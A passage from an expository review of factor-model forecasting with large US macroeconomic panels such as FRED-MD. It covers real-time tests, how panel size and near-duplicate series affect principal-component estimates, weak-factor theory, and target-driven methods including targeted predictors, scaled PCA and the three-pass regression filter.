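This suggests using a long sample to estimate the factors and a shorter one for the equation. Estimating k coefficients from T months of data raises the MSE by a fraction of roughly k/T, so ten coefficients add about 1.5% with 660 months and 4.2% with 240. The increase is larger for overlapping twelve-month targets, but still small compared with the 79% by which the outdated relation raised the MSE for core inflation. The forecaster must still decide how far back the shorter sample should go, and can't know at the time whether a recent run of errors reflects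 a break in the relation or bad luck.

The averages of the series may also have changed. Wang and colleagues dated one such shift to 2020 and found several earlier ones in FRED-MD. All six of their procedures placed a shift between late 1982 and late 1985, and several also found shifts around 1978, 2000–2001 and 2011. But of two older methods they applied to the same panel, one found no shifts and the other found only one, in 2017. Wang and colleagues warn that a date near a known economic event doesn't establish what caused the shift, or even that the procedure was right.

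A shift in averages can bias a forecast even if every loading stays the same. US industrial production grew by more than 3% a year between 1960 and 2000, but by well under 1% between 2000 and 2019. An equation estimated on all those years has too high a constant for the later period and will tend to predict too much growth. The AR has the same bias, so the ratio of the two models' errors may not reveal it.

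### Real-time and recent tests

Both the 2002 and 2015 experiments used revised data. Bernanke and Boivin ran their 2003 test on both real-time and revised data and found that the advantage of large datasets did not seem to depend on the revisions. Revisions to different series are partly unrelated, so they tend to cancel out in the factors, as other idiosyncratic movements do.

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright ran a harder test in 2009. For each Greenbook since 1979, they assembled a large set of series as the data stood at the time. The Greenbook is the Federal Reserve's internal forecast, produced by a large team of staff economists. This let them compare factor models and other large-dataset methods with both simple autoregressions and the Greenbook forecasts.

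For inflation, the best large-dataset methods were more accurate than the simple models, and the Greenbook was more accurate still. For GDP growth, the Greenbook's main advantage was its estimate of the current quarter, which Fed staff built from many early indicators. When Faust and Wright gave every method that estimate as a starting point, neither the large-dataset methods nor the Greenbook was much more accurate than an autoregression.

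Faust and Wright's result is almost the reverse of McCracken and Ng's, in which the factor helped with output but not with inflation. The tests differ in many ways. Faust and Wright's period includes the fall in inflation of the early 1980s, they forecast quarterly GDP instead of monthly production, and their large-dataset methods included more than a one-factor regression. Much of the factor's value for output may also come from describing the current state of the economy, which an AR based on a single series does poorly.

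Other evidence suggests that the gains for output are short-lived. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* examines the growth of real output and real investment, which are among the hardest series to forecast. Its comparisons include the published forecasts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Factor models were more accurate at short horizons, but the paper found no evidence that they made forecasts useful any further ahead. Stock and Watson's strong results at 24 months are evidence of longer-lasting gains, though they come from different series and mostly from the more predictable decades.

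A real-time test must also specify which published figure counts as the outcome, because agencies revise the data for years. Carriero and colleagues compared a range of models with an AR on FRED-MD vintages from August 1999 onward. They used the figures available six months later as the outcomes and excluded forecasts for the first half of 2020. A few months of the pandemic could otherwise determine the result.

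Some researchers have recently used the factor model as a benchmark and tried to improve on it. Martin and colleagues (2025) forecast industrial production one month ahead from January 2000 to December 2019, using 122 FRED-MD series, eight factors and a rolling window of 40 years. They then also tried to predict part of the idiosyncratic components. Their method sorts the series into groups whose idiosyncratic components move together, and lets each component depend on the previous month's values in its group.

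This reduced the MSE by about 4%, which suggests that eight factors leave a little useful information in the panel, but Martin and colleagues report no test of whether the gain could be due to chance. A more common approach, which uses a penalty to set most of the coefficients between series to zero, gave no improvement. Martin and colleagues also used revised data from a 2022 vintage and did not include an AR model, the simplest benchmark, so their results can't show whether the factors themselves improved on it in those twenty years.

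## When additional series improve a forecast and when they do not

FRED-MD has 126 series because it follows earlier panels, not because anyone has shown that 126 is the best number. A forecaster could add regional data and more price indices, or cut the panel to forty series. A new series can make the estimate of a factor already in the forecast more precise, reveal a factor that the old panel missed, or add noise.

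### What averaging can and cannot remove

Take N series, each equal to the factor plus noise with a variance of one. Their average is the factor plus the average noise. If every pair of noise terms has a correlation of ρ, the average noise has a variance of

(1 − ρ)/N + ρ

| Series | Noise variance, independent | Noise variance, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.123 |
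| 120 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 |

Averaging 120 series instead of 20 cuts the noise variance by five sixths if the noise is independent across series, but by only about a quarter if the noise in each pair of series has a correlation of 0.1. With that correlation, the variance stays above 0.1 however many series are added.

Even when the noise is independent across series, adding more series soon does little to improve the forecast. In the earlier example, the factor accounted for a quarter of the variance of each series. The squared correlation between the average of the series and the factor is then 0.87 with 20 series, 0.93 with 40 and 0.98 with 126. If the true factor would explain 20% of the target's variance, the estimated factor explains 17.4%, 18.6% and 19.5%, respectively. Going from 40 series to 126 therefore lowers the mean squared error by about 1%, which would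 be hard to detect in a few decades of forecasts.

Series also differ in quality. Suppose a forecaster has 20 series with a noise variance of 1 and adds 20 more with a noise variance of 4. The noise variance of the simple average rises from 0.050 to 0.0625. If the forecaster instead weights each series by the inverse of its noise variance, it falls to 0.040. In theory a noisy series never has to do harm, because the forecaster can give it little or no weight. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weights, and principal components estimate them without allowing for correlation between the noise terms.

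### Near-duplicates

Statistical agencies publish detailed data on some parts of the economy, so the easiest series to add are often variants of series already in the panel. The best-known study of this problem, Boivin and Ng's *Are more data always better for factor analysis?* (2006), considers a researcher who accidentally includes every series twice. Doubling the panel in this way leaves the noise in the estimated factor unchanged.

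Duplicating only some of the series does harm. If 20 series have independent noise and the forecaster adds 20 copies of one of them, that series makes up 21/40 of the average, and the noise variance rises from 0.05 to 0.29. Principal components would give the copies even more weight, because the first component is the combination that captures the most variance.

Most variants are not exact copies. If the noise in two equally good series has correlation ρ, together they are as informative as 2/(1 + ρ) series with independent noise. That is 1.33 series when ρ is 0.5 and 1.05 when ρ is 0.9.

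Adding many related series can also change which factor comes first. Suppose a panel has 20 series on real activity and 10 price indices. Every pair within a group has a correlation of 0.5, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5 for the real series and 5.5 for prices, so the first factor is real activity. If the forecaster adds 15 price sub-indices, the eigenvalue for prices rises to 13 and the first factor becomes prices. An employment forecast that uses only the first factor then loses the information on real activity, even though every real series is still in the panel. Including the second factor recovers almost all of it.

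Boivin and Ng found both problems in the 147 monthly series from Stock and Watson's 2002 experiment. Three factors explained only 8% of the variance of the consumer price index (CPI), but six explained 68%, because price series dominated one of the later factors. Even with six factors, many series had correlated idiosyncratic components. The correlation was 0.99 between two measures of durable goods orders, and 115 of the 147 series had a correlation above 0.5 with at least one other series.

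Boivin and Ng found an average absolute correlation of about 0.1 between idiosyncratic components, the same size as in the table above. Some of the correlations in the real panel are negative, however, so part of the noise still cancels and the table overstates the harm.

### When a factor is weak

Adding series that are unrelated to the factor can make the estimate of it worse. Their correct weight is zero, but principal component analysis estimates the weights from a limited number of months, and an unrelated series will have some correlation with the factor by chance. The resulting errors are small for a strong factor but can ruin the estimate of a weak one.

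Two quantities determine how large they are. One is c = N/T, the number of series divided by the number of months. The other is the signal strength s. For a factor with a variance of one, s is the sum of the squared loadings of all the series, divided by the noise variance of a single series. The squared correlation between the true and the estimated factor is approximately

(1 − c/s²) / (1 + 1/s)

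if s² is larger than c, and zero otherwise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derive this limit for large matrices with independent, normally distributed noise. The denominator gives the accuracy that the forecaster would have with the correct weights, and the term c/s² is the penalty for having to estimate them.

The next table applies the formula to 780 months of data. It starts with 126 series and adds 126 more, which are either pure noise or as informative as the original ones:

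| Signal strength s in the original panel | 126 series | With 126 pure-noise series added | With 126 equally informative series added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A signal strength of 1 is very low. It could mean that the factor explains less than 1% of the variance of each of the 126 series, or that it explains a fifth of the variance in four series and none in the others. Doubling the panel by adding noise series cuts the squared correlation for such a factor from 0.42 to 0.34. For a factor with a strength of 20, as a business-cycle factor might have, it falls by less than 0.001.

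New series can be worth adding even if they are weaker than the original ones. If the original signal strength is 1, the larger panel breaks even when the new series raise it to 1.19. This requires their squared loadings to be, on average, only about a fifth as large as those of the original series.

Short samples make the problem worse. In a ten-year window, 126 series and 120 months give a c of 1.05, and the factor with a strength of 1 cannot be recovered at all, even without added noise. Kim and Lee developed their Bayesian method for panels with many series and few observations, where ordinary principal components become unstable. Their Korean panel has 149 series and 64 quarters, so by this formula a factor needs a strength above 1.5 to be even partly recovered.

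Onatski (2007), in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*, obtained the same formula for factors that can be persistent and need not be normally distributed. He explains the loss of accuracy geometrically. In a panel with many series, some combination of the noise terms always appears to move together by chance. Principal components capture as much common variation as possible, so they mix the true factor with this spurious one and, below the threshold, contain only the spurious one.

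When a factor is below the threshold, the eigenvalues do not reveal the problem either. With 126 series and 780 months, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.97 for pure noise, and such a factor leaves it unchanged. A factor with a strength of 1 raises it to 2.32. After the forecaster adds 126 noise series, the largest eigenvalue is 2.46 for pure noise and 2.65 with that factor, so the factor is harder to tell from noise and its estimate is less accurate.

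Onatski tested the formula on simulated data with one persistent factor. The formula was reasonably accurate for 40 series and 20 periods, and very accurate for 200 series and 100 periods. But the simulated noise was independent across series and over time, unlike the noise in FRED-MD. Persistent or correlated noise produces larger spurious factors, so the threshold for FRED-MD is probably higher than the formula implies.

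### A more favourable theory

Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, are more optimistic. They assume that the sum of squared loadings grows in proportion to N^α as the panel grows. An α of 1 is the usual strong-factor assumption, and an α of 0 is Onatski's case, in which the sum stops growing. They prove that principal components still converge to the true factors for any α above 0, as long as N^(1−α)/T goes to zero. If the factors differ in strength, the conditions must hold for the weakest one.

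The estimated factor converges more slowly when α is lower. Its average squared error is roughly 1/N^α, ignoring a constant and a second term that is tiny here. With an α of 1, doubling the panel from 126 to 252 series halves the error, from 0.008 to 0.004. With an α of 0.5, the error is much larger and falls by only about 29%, from 0.089 to 0.063.

The usual standard errors in the forecasting equation are valid only under stronger conditions than convergence requires. α has to be above 0.5, and √T/N^α, rather than √T/N, has to be close to zero. For 126 series and 780 months, that ratio is 0.22 with an α of 1 and 0.74 with an α of 0.75. When the factors are fairly weak, the forecast can therefore be usable even though the standard errors are unreliable. *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors* (Choi and Yuan, 2024) extends this theory to weaker factors than Bai and Ng's results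 on inference allow.

Bai and Ng's result and Onatski's nearly agree for a given panel. If α is 0.5 and N is 126, the sum of squared loadings is about 11, and Onatski's formula leaves 8% of the factor's variance unexplained, against Bai and Ng's 9%. The results differ as the panel grows because their assumptions differ. Onatski keeps the total signal fixed, so new series add only noise, whereas Bai and Ng assume that every series has a non-negligible common component, which rules out adding pure noise. Forecasters cannot observe α, which describes a hypothetical sequence of ever larger panels, so in practice the usefulness of additional series depends on whether those particular series respond to the factor.

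### Revealing a new factor

The same formula shows that adding a few well-chosen series can greatly improve the estimate of a weak factor. Suppose three of the 126 series respond to a regional housing factor, which explains 13% of the variance of each. The factor's signal strength is 0.45, just above the threshold, and the squared correlation between the true and estimated factor is only 0.06. Adding ten similar series raises the signal strength to 1.95 and the squared correlation to 0.63.

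Factors of this kind seem to be common. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* (2019) finds strong evidence, in a large panel of US indicators, of factors that affect only an unknown subset of the series. Such factors would also explain why the eigenvalues of real panels decline gradually instead of dropping sharply after the last factor. Onatski noticed this gradual decline in a panel of 148 indicators, where none of the first 20 eigenvalues was more than 1.75 times the next.

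A factor revealed by additional series improves the forecast only if the target depends on it. Ten more housing series might help predict construction employment but not consumer prices. The forecaster also has to include the new factor in the forecasting equation, which requires estimating another coefficient.

### Boivin and Ng's simulations

Boivin and Ng used two sets of simulations to find out how much the composition of a panel matters. The first had up to three factors and three kinds of series:

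- 20 to 60 clean series, with moderate and independent noise
- up to 15 noisy series, with larger but still independent noise
- up to 60 series whose noise was correlated with that of some clean series.

They simulated each of 12,150 combinations of these and other settings a thousand times. They measured the accuracy of the estimated factors as the share of the true factors' variation that they capture, then regressed this accuracy on the settings.

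Each extra clean series raised this share by a little under one percentage point at first. The first noisy series raised it by almost two points, but each further one added less. By Boivin and Ng's coefficients, the total gain from noisy series peaks at about 11 series, and each one after that reduces it. They put the turning point at about 22, but that is where the total gain has fallen back to zero, and it lies outside the range they simulated. Even the coefficients overstate the benefit of noisy series, because the regression holds constant the average share of variance that the factors explain, which noisy series lower.

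Series with correlated noise lowered the share from the start, the first by about half a point. Using too few factors lowered it far more, by about 22 points for each missing factor. A forecaster with 60 good series and one factor too few would do better to add a factor than to search for more data.

The second set of simulations had two factors and two targets. Target A depended only on factor 1, and target B only on factor 2. The errors in this table are squared distances from the best possible forecast, relative to the variation in that forecast, so a value near 1 means that the forecast is useless:

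| Panel | Series | Factors used | Share of true factors captured | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 series for factor 2 only | 20 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 20 for each factor | 40 | 1 | 0.499 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| 20 for each factor | 40 | 2 | 0.944 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Same, plus 40 of pure noise | 80 | 2 | 0.942 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Same 40, plus 60 weakly related series | 100 | 1 | 0.502 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
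| Same 40, plus 60 weakly related series | 100 | 2 | 0.955 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Forecasts from forty informative series were almost as accurate as those from a hundred. Adding forty series of pure noise barely reduced accuracy, as the formula for weak factors would suggest, since the signal strengths of the two factors here are about 47 and 15.

The panel's composition mattered much more when the forecast used only one factor. With 20 series for each factor, the first principal component followed factor 1, whose series had the higher loadings, and the forecast of B was worthless. A panel of only the 20 series for factor 2 forecast B well. Boivin and Ng call this problem oversampling, meaning that the panel contains more information about one factor than about another. In the simulation, using two factors solved the problem without deleting data.

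### Cutting 147 series to 33

Boivin and Ng then tested smaller panels on real data. They forecast Stock and Watson's eight targets twelve months ahead, from 1971 to 1997, and used a criterion to choose how many factors to include, up to six.

Their screening rule uses the idiosyncratic components from a first factor model. For each series, the rule drops the other series whose idiosyncratic component has the highest absolute correlation with its own. If two series are each other's closest match, the rule keeps the one that the factors explain better. This leaves 71 series. A stricter version also drops the second-closest matches, which leaves 33.

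They also tried keeping all the series but giving them different weights, by minimising

(1/NT) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ eᵢₜ²

where eᵢₜ is the idiosyncratic component. One version sets the weight wᵢ to the inverse of the component's variance. The other uses the inverse of its average absolute covariance with all the components, so a series with many near-duplicates counts for less.

The table gives average errors relative to an autoregression with four lags. Boivin and Ng don't specify the type of ratio, but their 0.63 for industrial production equals Stock and Watson's MSE ratio with two factors, so these are probably MSE ratios too. The two columns for each kind of target differ in the number of factors in the first model, which the screening and the weights depend on:

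| Panel | Series | Real targets, six factors first | Real targets, three factors first | Price targets, six factors first | Price targets, three factors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 147 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Closest matches dropped | 71 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Second-closest also dropped | 33 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Closest dropped, using past data only | 71 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
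| Second-closest also dropped, using past data only | 33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Weighted by inverse variance | 147 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Weighted by inverse covariance | 147 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Boivin and Ng conclude that about 40 screened series often forecast as well as all 147, or better. The table supports "as well" more than "better". With six factors in the first model, the 33 series beat the full panel for real activity, 0.72 against 0.76 (lower is better). With three factors, they did far worse, at 0.94, probably because three factors are too few and leave common movements in the idiosyncratic components. The rule then deletes informative series as if they were duplicates.

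The 33 series in the third row also benefited from hindsight, because Boivin and Ng chose them using data from the whole sample. When they screened with past data only, the 33 series forecast real activity about as well as the full panel and prices slightly worse, even though the full panel is more than four times as large. This fits the earlier calculation, in which going from 40 series to 126 lowered the error by only about 1%.

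Weighting series looks more promising than deleting them. Weighting by inverse covariance improved the forecasts of real activity with either first model and did not worsen those of prices. Boivin and Ng also forecast each of the 147 series, and this weighting beat the unweighted factors for about 65% of them. The unweighted factors were the best of all the methods for only about 10%.

Panels built from one part of the economy gave the largest differences:

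| Source of the factors | Series | Real targets | Price targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Output, employment, trade and consumption | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Housing, inventories, orders and stock prices | 41 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| One factor from each of the three groups | 147 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The 46 financial and price series gave much better forecasts of real activity than the full panel did, but worse forecasts of prices than an autoregression. Real series added nothing to forecasts of real activity, and neither did the first factor in Stock and Watson's test. No single panel was best for every target, which is a reason to choose series according to the variable being forecast.

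These results come from a period when interest rate spreads predicted output well. In McCracken and Ng's later test, the factor that mostly measures those spreads stopped helping after 1990, so the advantage of the 46 series may not have lasted. Boivin and Ng give no standard errors for the differences between panels, and with 27 years of overlapping forecasts, several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

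### Other evidence on panel size and detail

Mark Watson found in 2000 that going beyond about 50 series improved forecasts only modestly. In 2003, Robert Inklaar and colleagues found that business-cycle indicators from a large dataset were not clearly better than traditional NBER-type indicators. Giovanni Caggiano, George Kapetanios and Vincent Labhard repeated the screening exercise for several euro-area countries in 2009, and their preferred panels sometimes contained only a fifth of the original series.

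Alvarez, Camacho and Perez-Quiros, in *Finite Sample Performance of Small versus Large Scale Dynamic Factor Models*, compared small and large dynamic factor models, which describe how the factor evolves over time. In their simulations, the small models did better when series from the same category had highly correlated noise or when the panel oversampled a category. The advantage was largest when the factor or the noise was very persistent. They then sorted 147 US indicators into 13 categories. A model with one representative series per category did about as well at forecasting as the model with all 147, and sometimes better.

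Persistence reduces the amount of independent information in a sample. A slow-moving noise term that is high this month will probably be high next month too, so adding months does less to average it out. This affects housing starts in FRED-MD, which enter in log levels, more than it affects monthly growth rates.

There is also evidence for larger panels. In Dijk and Cho's random subsets of FRED-MD, the largest eigenvalue grows steadily with the number of series, which suggests that the typical series adds signal about the first factor, as Bai and Ng's theory requires. But adding series beyond the first 40 or 50 improves the estimate of that factor only slightly.

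It can be hard to establish even that factors improve a forecast, because different tests can disagree. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (2024) used the July 2024 vintage of FRED-MD to forecast 14 series one month ahead, comparing a one-lag autoregression with the same equation plus factors. For the unemployment rate, three of the four tests clearly favoured the factors, with p-values of 0.000, but the fourth had a p-value of 0.628. Because the comparison was between factors and no factors, it does not show whether 40 series would have done as well as the full panel.

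McCracken and Ng observe that the size of a panel depends mainly on how much detail the researcher wants. Most forecasting studies with monthly data use 100 to 150 series, but Stock and Watson collected 270 disaggregated series for a 2014 study of turning points. In principle, replacing an index with its components loses no information, because the components determine the index, and the forecaster can then give less weight to an industry with a strike. But when an agency combines ten sub-indices into one, it averages out much of their noise, using weights that reflect each one's share of the economy. If the ten are instead entered separately in a standard factor estimate, that part of the economy has far more influence on the factors than it would with one index.

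### What to check before adding a series

A forecast uses the factor's value in the latest month, which can be estimated only from series already published for that month. If 40 of 126 series are available and the factor explains a quarter of the variance of each, the squared correlation between the estimated and true factor is 0.93 rather than 0.98. The EM procedure fills in missing values from the factors, so a late series adds nothing for that month, however closely it follows the economy. It can still improve the estimates of past factors and the regression coefficients. In 2015, FRED published consumer sentiment with a one-year delay, so the series lost its main advantage as an early indicator. A series that follows the economy less closely can improve a forecast more if it is published five weeks earlier.

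The forecaster can regress the new series on the existing factors and look at the share of its variance they explain. Seasonal patterns and data errors can lower this share, so the forecaster should rule those out first. If the share is still low, the series is mostly noise or belongs to a factor the panel does not yet show. Adding a few related series and re-estimating the factors can help distinguish between the two.

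**Overlap with existing series.** The next step is to correlate the residual from that regression with the idiosyncratic components of the other series. If the highest correlation is 0.9, the new series adds about a twentieth of an independent one. It may still be worth using in place of the existing one if it is released earlier or has a longer history. This check works only if the first factor model has enough factors, as the failure of the 33-series panel shows.

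Adding series can change the order of the factors, so the forecaster should estimate the factors with and without the new series and compare them. If the first factor barely changes, the addition is harmless but probably unimportant. If two factors swap places, an equation that uses only the first has become a different model, and the forecaster should reconsider how many factors to include.

The forecaster can run the pseudo-out-of-sample test with and without the additional series. Both runs should use the same months and the same equation, and any screening should be repeated at each date with past data only. A difference of 1% or 2% in the mean squared error could easily be due to chance, and someone who tries twenty candidate series will probably find one that seems to help. A series that will be discontinued or redefined in a few years may not be worth maintaining for a small gain.

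## Selecting and weighting series for the variable being forecast

Principal components are the same whatever variable is being forecast. The largest factor is the one that moves the most series, and it may be of little use for predicting the target. Suppose a panel has 80 series on real activity and 20 interest rate spreads. Every pair within a group has a correlation of 0.5, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The two largest eigenvalues are then 40.5 for real activity and 10.5 for spreads, so the first two components explain 40.5% and 10.5% of the panel's variance. Suppose also that the target is related only to the spread factor, which explains 20% of the target's variance. A forecast from the first component alone explains none of that variance, and adding the second component raises the share explained to 19%.

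Keeping both components is enough here because the useful factor comes second. If it came eighth, the forecaster would have to estimate seven coefficients whose true value is zero, or search among the components for the right one. If the useful factor were weak, the components might not capture it at all. Economists have therefore developed methods that use the target variable in estimating the factors.

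### Targeted predictors

Bai and Ng (2008), in *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, choose the series first and extract factors only from those. The simpler of their two procedures uses t-statistics:

1. For each series, regress the target on a constant, four lags of the target's monthly values and that series. The t-statistic on the series measures what it adds to an AR.
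2. Drop every series whose t-statistic is below a threshold in absolute value.
3. Extract factors from the remaining series by principal components.
4. Choose factors and lags with the BIC, estimate the forecasting equation and make the forecast.

In the example, each spread has a correlation of about 0.32 with the target. With ten years of data, its t-statistic is typically about 3.6, so nearly all 20 spreads pass a threshold of 1.65. On average, about 10% of the real-activity series, or eight, pass by chance. In the smaller panel, the eigenvalues are about 10.5 for spreads and 4.5 for real activity, so the spread factor, which is the useful one, now comes first. But the real-activity series share a factor, so they tend to pass or fail together. In some samples dozens pass, and the real-activity factor can come first again.

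Because this procedure tests the series one at a time, it can keep many near-duplicates. Bai and Ng instead use least angle regression (LARS), an algorithm closely related to the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients and sets many of them to zero. LARS starts with the series most correlated with the target and raises its coefficient until another series is equally correlated with the part still unexplained. It then moves both coefficients together until a third series is equally correlated with what remains, and so on. A near-duplicate of a series already in the regression enters late because most of what it could explain has already been explained. Bai and Ng extracted factors from the first 30 series to enter under a variant called the elastic net, which is less likely to pick a single series from a correlated group.

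#### The results for inflation

The 2006 draft, Bai and Ng (2006), *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, tested both procedures on 132 monthly US series from 1960 to 2003. The target was the change in consumer price inflation, and the forecasts began in March 1970 with ten years of data. These are MSE ratios against an AR with four lags, for a t-statistic threshold of 1.65 and the middle of three elastic net settings:

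| Months ahead | Factors from all 132 series | Factors from series screened by t-statistic | Factors from 30 series chosen by LARS | Same, with squared series as candidates | Five best series, no factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Screening by t-statistic helped at one month, but at 12 and 24 months it did worse than the full panel at all three thresholds that Bai and Ng tried. LARS did better than the full panel at every horizon, but only by 2% to 5%. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from differences in set-up. Bai and Ng repeat the full-panel results beside each threshold, and the ratio at 24 months is 0.49 beside two thresholds and 0.52 beside the third, although the threshold can't affect a forecast that uses every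 series.

When LARS could also choose from the squares of the series, its MSE fell by about 10% at twelve months. Bai and Ng describe this version as the best at 24 months too, but by their own figures it is much less accurate than the plain factors.

For the 1990s alone, forecasts using factors from the full panel had a ratio of 0.69 at twelve months. Two differences may explain why McCracken and Ng found that the first factor made inflation forecasts worse after 1990. Bai and Ng's equation could use any of ten factors, and their test ended before the 2008 recession, when the old relation between activity and inflation harmed forecasts most.

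Bai and Ng also forecast four measures of real activity twelve months ahead. Over the whole period, LARS lowered the ratio for employment from 0.70 to 0.61 and for industrial production from 0.55 to 0.51. In the 1990s, however, it made forecasts worse. The ratio for industrial production was 1.06 with the full panel, 1.33 with t-statistic screening and 1.42 with LARS. A likely reason is that the procedures picked series that had predicted output well in the 1970s and 1980s but then stopped doing so. Using the full panel reduces this risk because the forecast doesn't depend on a few selected series.

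### Scaled principal components

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaled PCA*, keep every series but change its weight:

1. Standardise each series and regress the future target on that series alone.
2. Multiply the series by the estimated slope.
3. Extract principal components from the scaled series, without standardising again.
4. Use the components in the forecasting equation.

A series with a slope near zero ends up with almost no variance, so it hardly affects the components. If the target in the 100-series example also has a variance of one, the slopes are about 0.32 for the spreads. The true slopes for the real-activity series are zero, but with 120 months of data the estimates are about 0.09 in size by chance. Scaling multiplies each series' variance by its squared slope, which changes the eigenvalues to about 1.1 for the spreads and 0.3 for real activity, reversing their order.

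The documentation of the R package sdim reproduces one of Huang and colleagues' tests. It forecasts growth in industrial production one month ahead with 123 FRED-MD series, from January 1985 to December 2019. The figures are percentage reductions in MSE relative to an AR with at most one lag:

| Number of factors | Principal components | Scaled principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.7% |
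| 2 | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 13.2% |

With one factor, ordinary and scaled principal components were nearly equally accurate. Adding more factors made the forecast slightly worse with ordinary components but kept improving it with scaled ones. With five factors, scaling lowered the MSE by about 6%, which corresponds to a typical error about 3% smaller.

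A one-lag benchmark is easy to beat, so part of the gain over the AR may come from earlier months of output growth that the benchmark leaves out. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two factor methods, since both add factors to the same AR. Unlike Bai and Ng's screening, the scaling regression doesn't control for the target's own lags, so when the target is industrial production, a sub-index of production can get a large weight for information already in the AR.

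A thesis by Geenen lists the full test's four targets as inflation, industrial production, unemployment and S&P 500 volatility. Huang and colleagues report that scaling did better "in general", and prove that it beats ordinary components when the data meet certain conditions. An earlier paper also titled *Scaled PCA* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) predicted bond returns from real-time macroeconomic data. Targeted predictors and partial least squares gave similar results in that paper, so using the target may matter more than how it is used.

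### The three-pass regression filter

*The three-pass regression filter* (Kelly and Pruitt, 2015) replaces principal components with three sets of ordinary regressions. The method requires at least one proxy, an observed series that depends on the factors relevant to the target. The target itself can be used as the proxy.

1. For each series, regress its monthly values on the proxy. The slope measures how strongly the series responds to the relevant factor.
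2. For each month, regress that month's values of all the series on their slopes from step 1. The slope of this regression is the factor's value for the month.
3. Regress the future target on the factor, and use the result to forecast.

Suppose three series have slopes of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in step 1, and stand at 1.0, 2.0 and −0.6 this month. The regression across the three series has a slope of

(0.4 × 1.0 + 0 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.64/0.32 = 2.0

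The factor is therefore 2.0. The middle series has the largest value but does not affect the factor, because its slope equals the average of the three slopes, which is zero.

The forecaster needs one proxy for each factor that matters for the target. Economic theory can suggest the proxies, or the forecaster can use the target as the first proxy and the errors of the resulting forecast as the next. *The Three-Pass Regression Filter* (Kelly and Pruitt, 2011 draft) proves that the forecast converges to the best possible one as both the number of series and the number of time periods grow, even if irrelevant factors dominate the panel. The filter is also easy to use with missing data, since each regression can use whatever values are available.

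Kelly and Pruitt object to screening because an irrelevant factor may affect every series. Suppose all 100 series respond equally to a large irrelevant factor, but when a small useful factor rises, half of them rise and half fall by the same amount. Every series then predicts the target equally well, so screening keeps them all. Scaling multiplies the series by slopes of equal size, which can change their signs but not the principal components. The filter takes the difference between the rising and falling halves, which cancels the large factor.

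But the filter can fail where the other methods work. In the earlier example, with 80 real-activity series and 20 spreads, the slopes are 0.32 for the spreads and about zero for the real-activity series. The regression in step 2 includes a constant, so the estimated factor is proportional to the average spread minus the average of the real-activity series. This difference includes the irrelevant factor, so the forecast explains only about 10% of the target's variance instead of 19%. Kelly and Pruitt's proof excludes this case by assuming that loadings on different factors are uncorrelated across series. Partial least squares, a special case of the filter, omits the constants in the first two steps and would recover the average spread here.

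Kelly and Pruitt tested the filter on a quarterly US macroeconomic panel from Mark Watson and found that it forecast key aggregates significantly better than autoregressions did. Jat and Padha develop a version for nonlinear relationships in *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter* (2024, revised December 2025).

### Weak factors and combined methods

Selecting series can reveal a factor that is too weak to find in the full panel. In a ten-year window of 126 series, principal components cannot recover a factor with a signal strength of 1. If five series carry all of that signal and the forecaster keeps only those five, the same formula gives a squared correlation of about 0.48 between the estimated and true factor. But the forecaster has to identify the five series, which is also harder in a short window.

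*Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) describes supervised principal components, a method built on this idea. The method selects the series that best predict the target, extracts one factor from them and removes that factor from the data. It then selects series again, which may be different ones, to find the next factor. The original version came from cancer research, where there were far more genes than patients. Hounyo and Li added scaling to the selection step in 2026 but did not prove that the combination works.

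*A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also screens the series and then scales those that remain. Its test used 54 Chinese macroeconomic series, so it checks whether such methods work outside the United States but offers no direct evidence about FRED-MD.

### What selection costs

If none of the 126 series predicted the target, a t-statistic threshold of 1.65 would still select about 13 of them. A threshold of 2.58 would select about one, but when some series are useful, it would also reject those only modestly related to the target.

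The choices are unstable as well. Bai and Ng recorded how often the 1.65 threshold selected each of the 132 series as they moved through the sample:

| Share of months in which a series passed | Series, one month ahead | Series, twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 13 | 54 |
| 20% to 80% | 59 | 36 |
| Under 20% | 60 | 42 |

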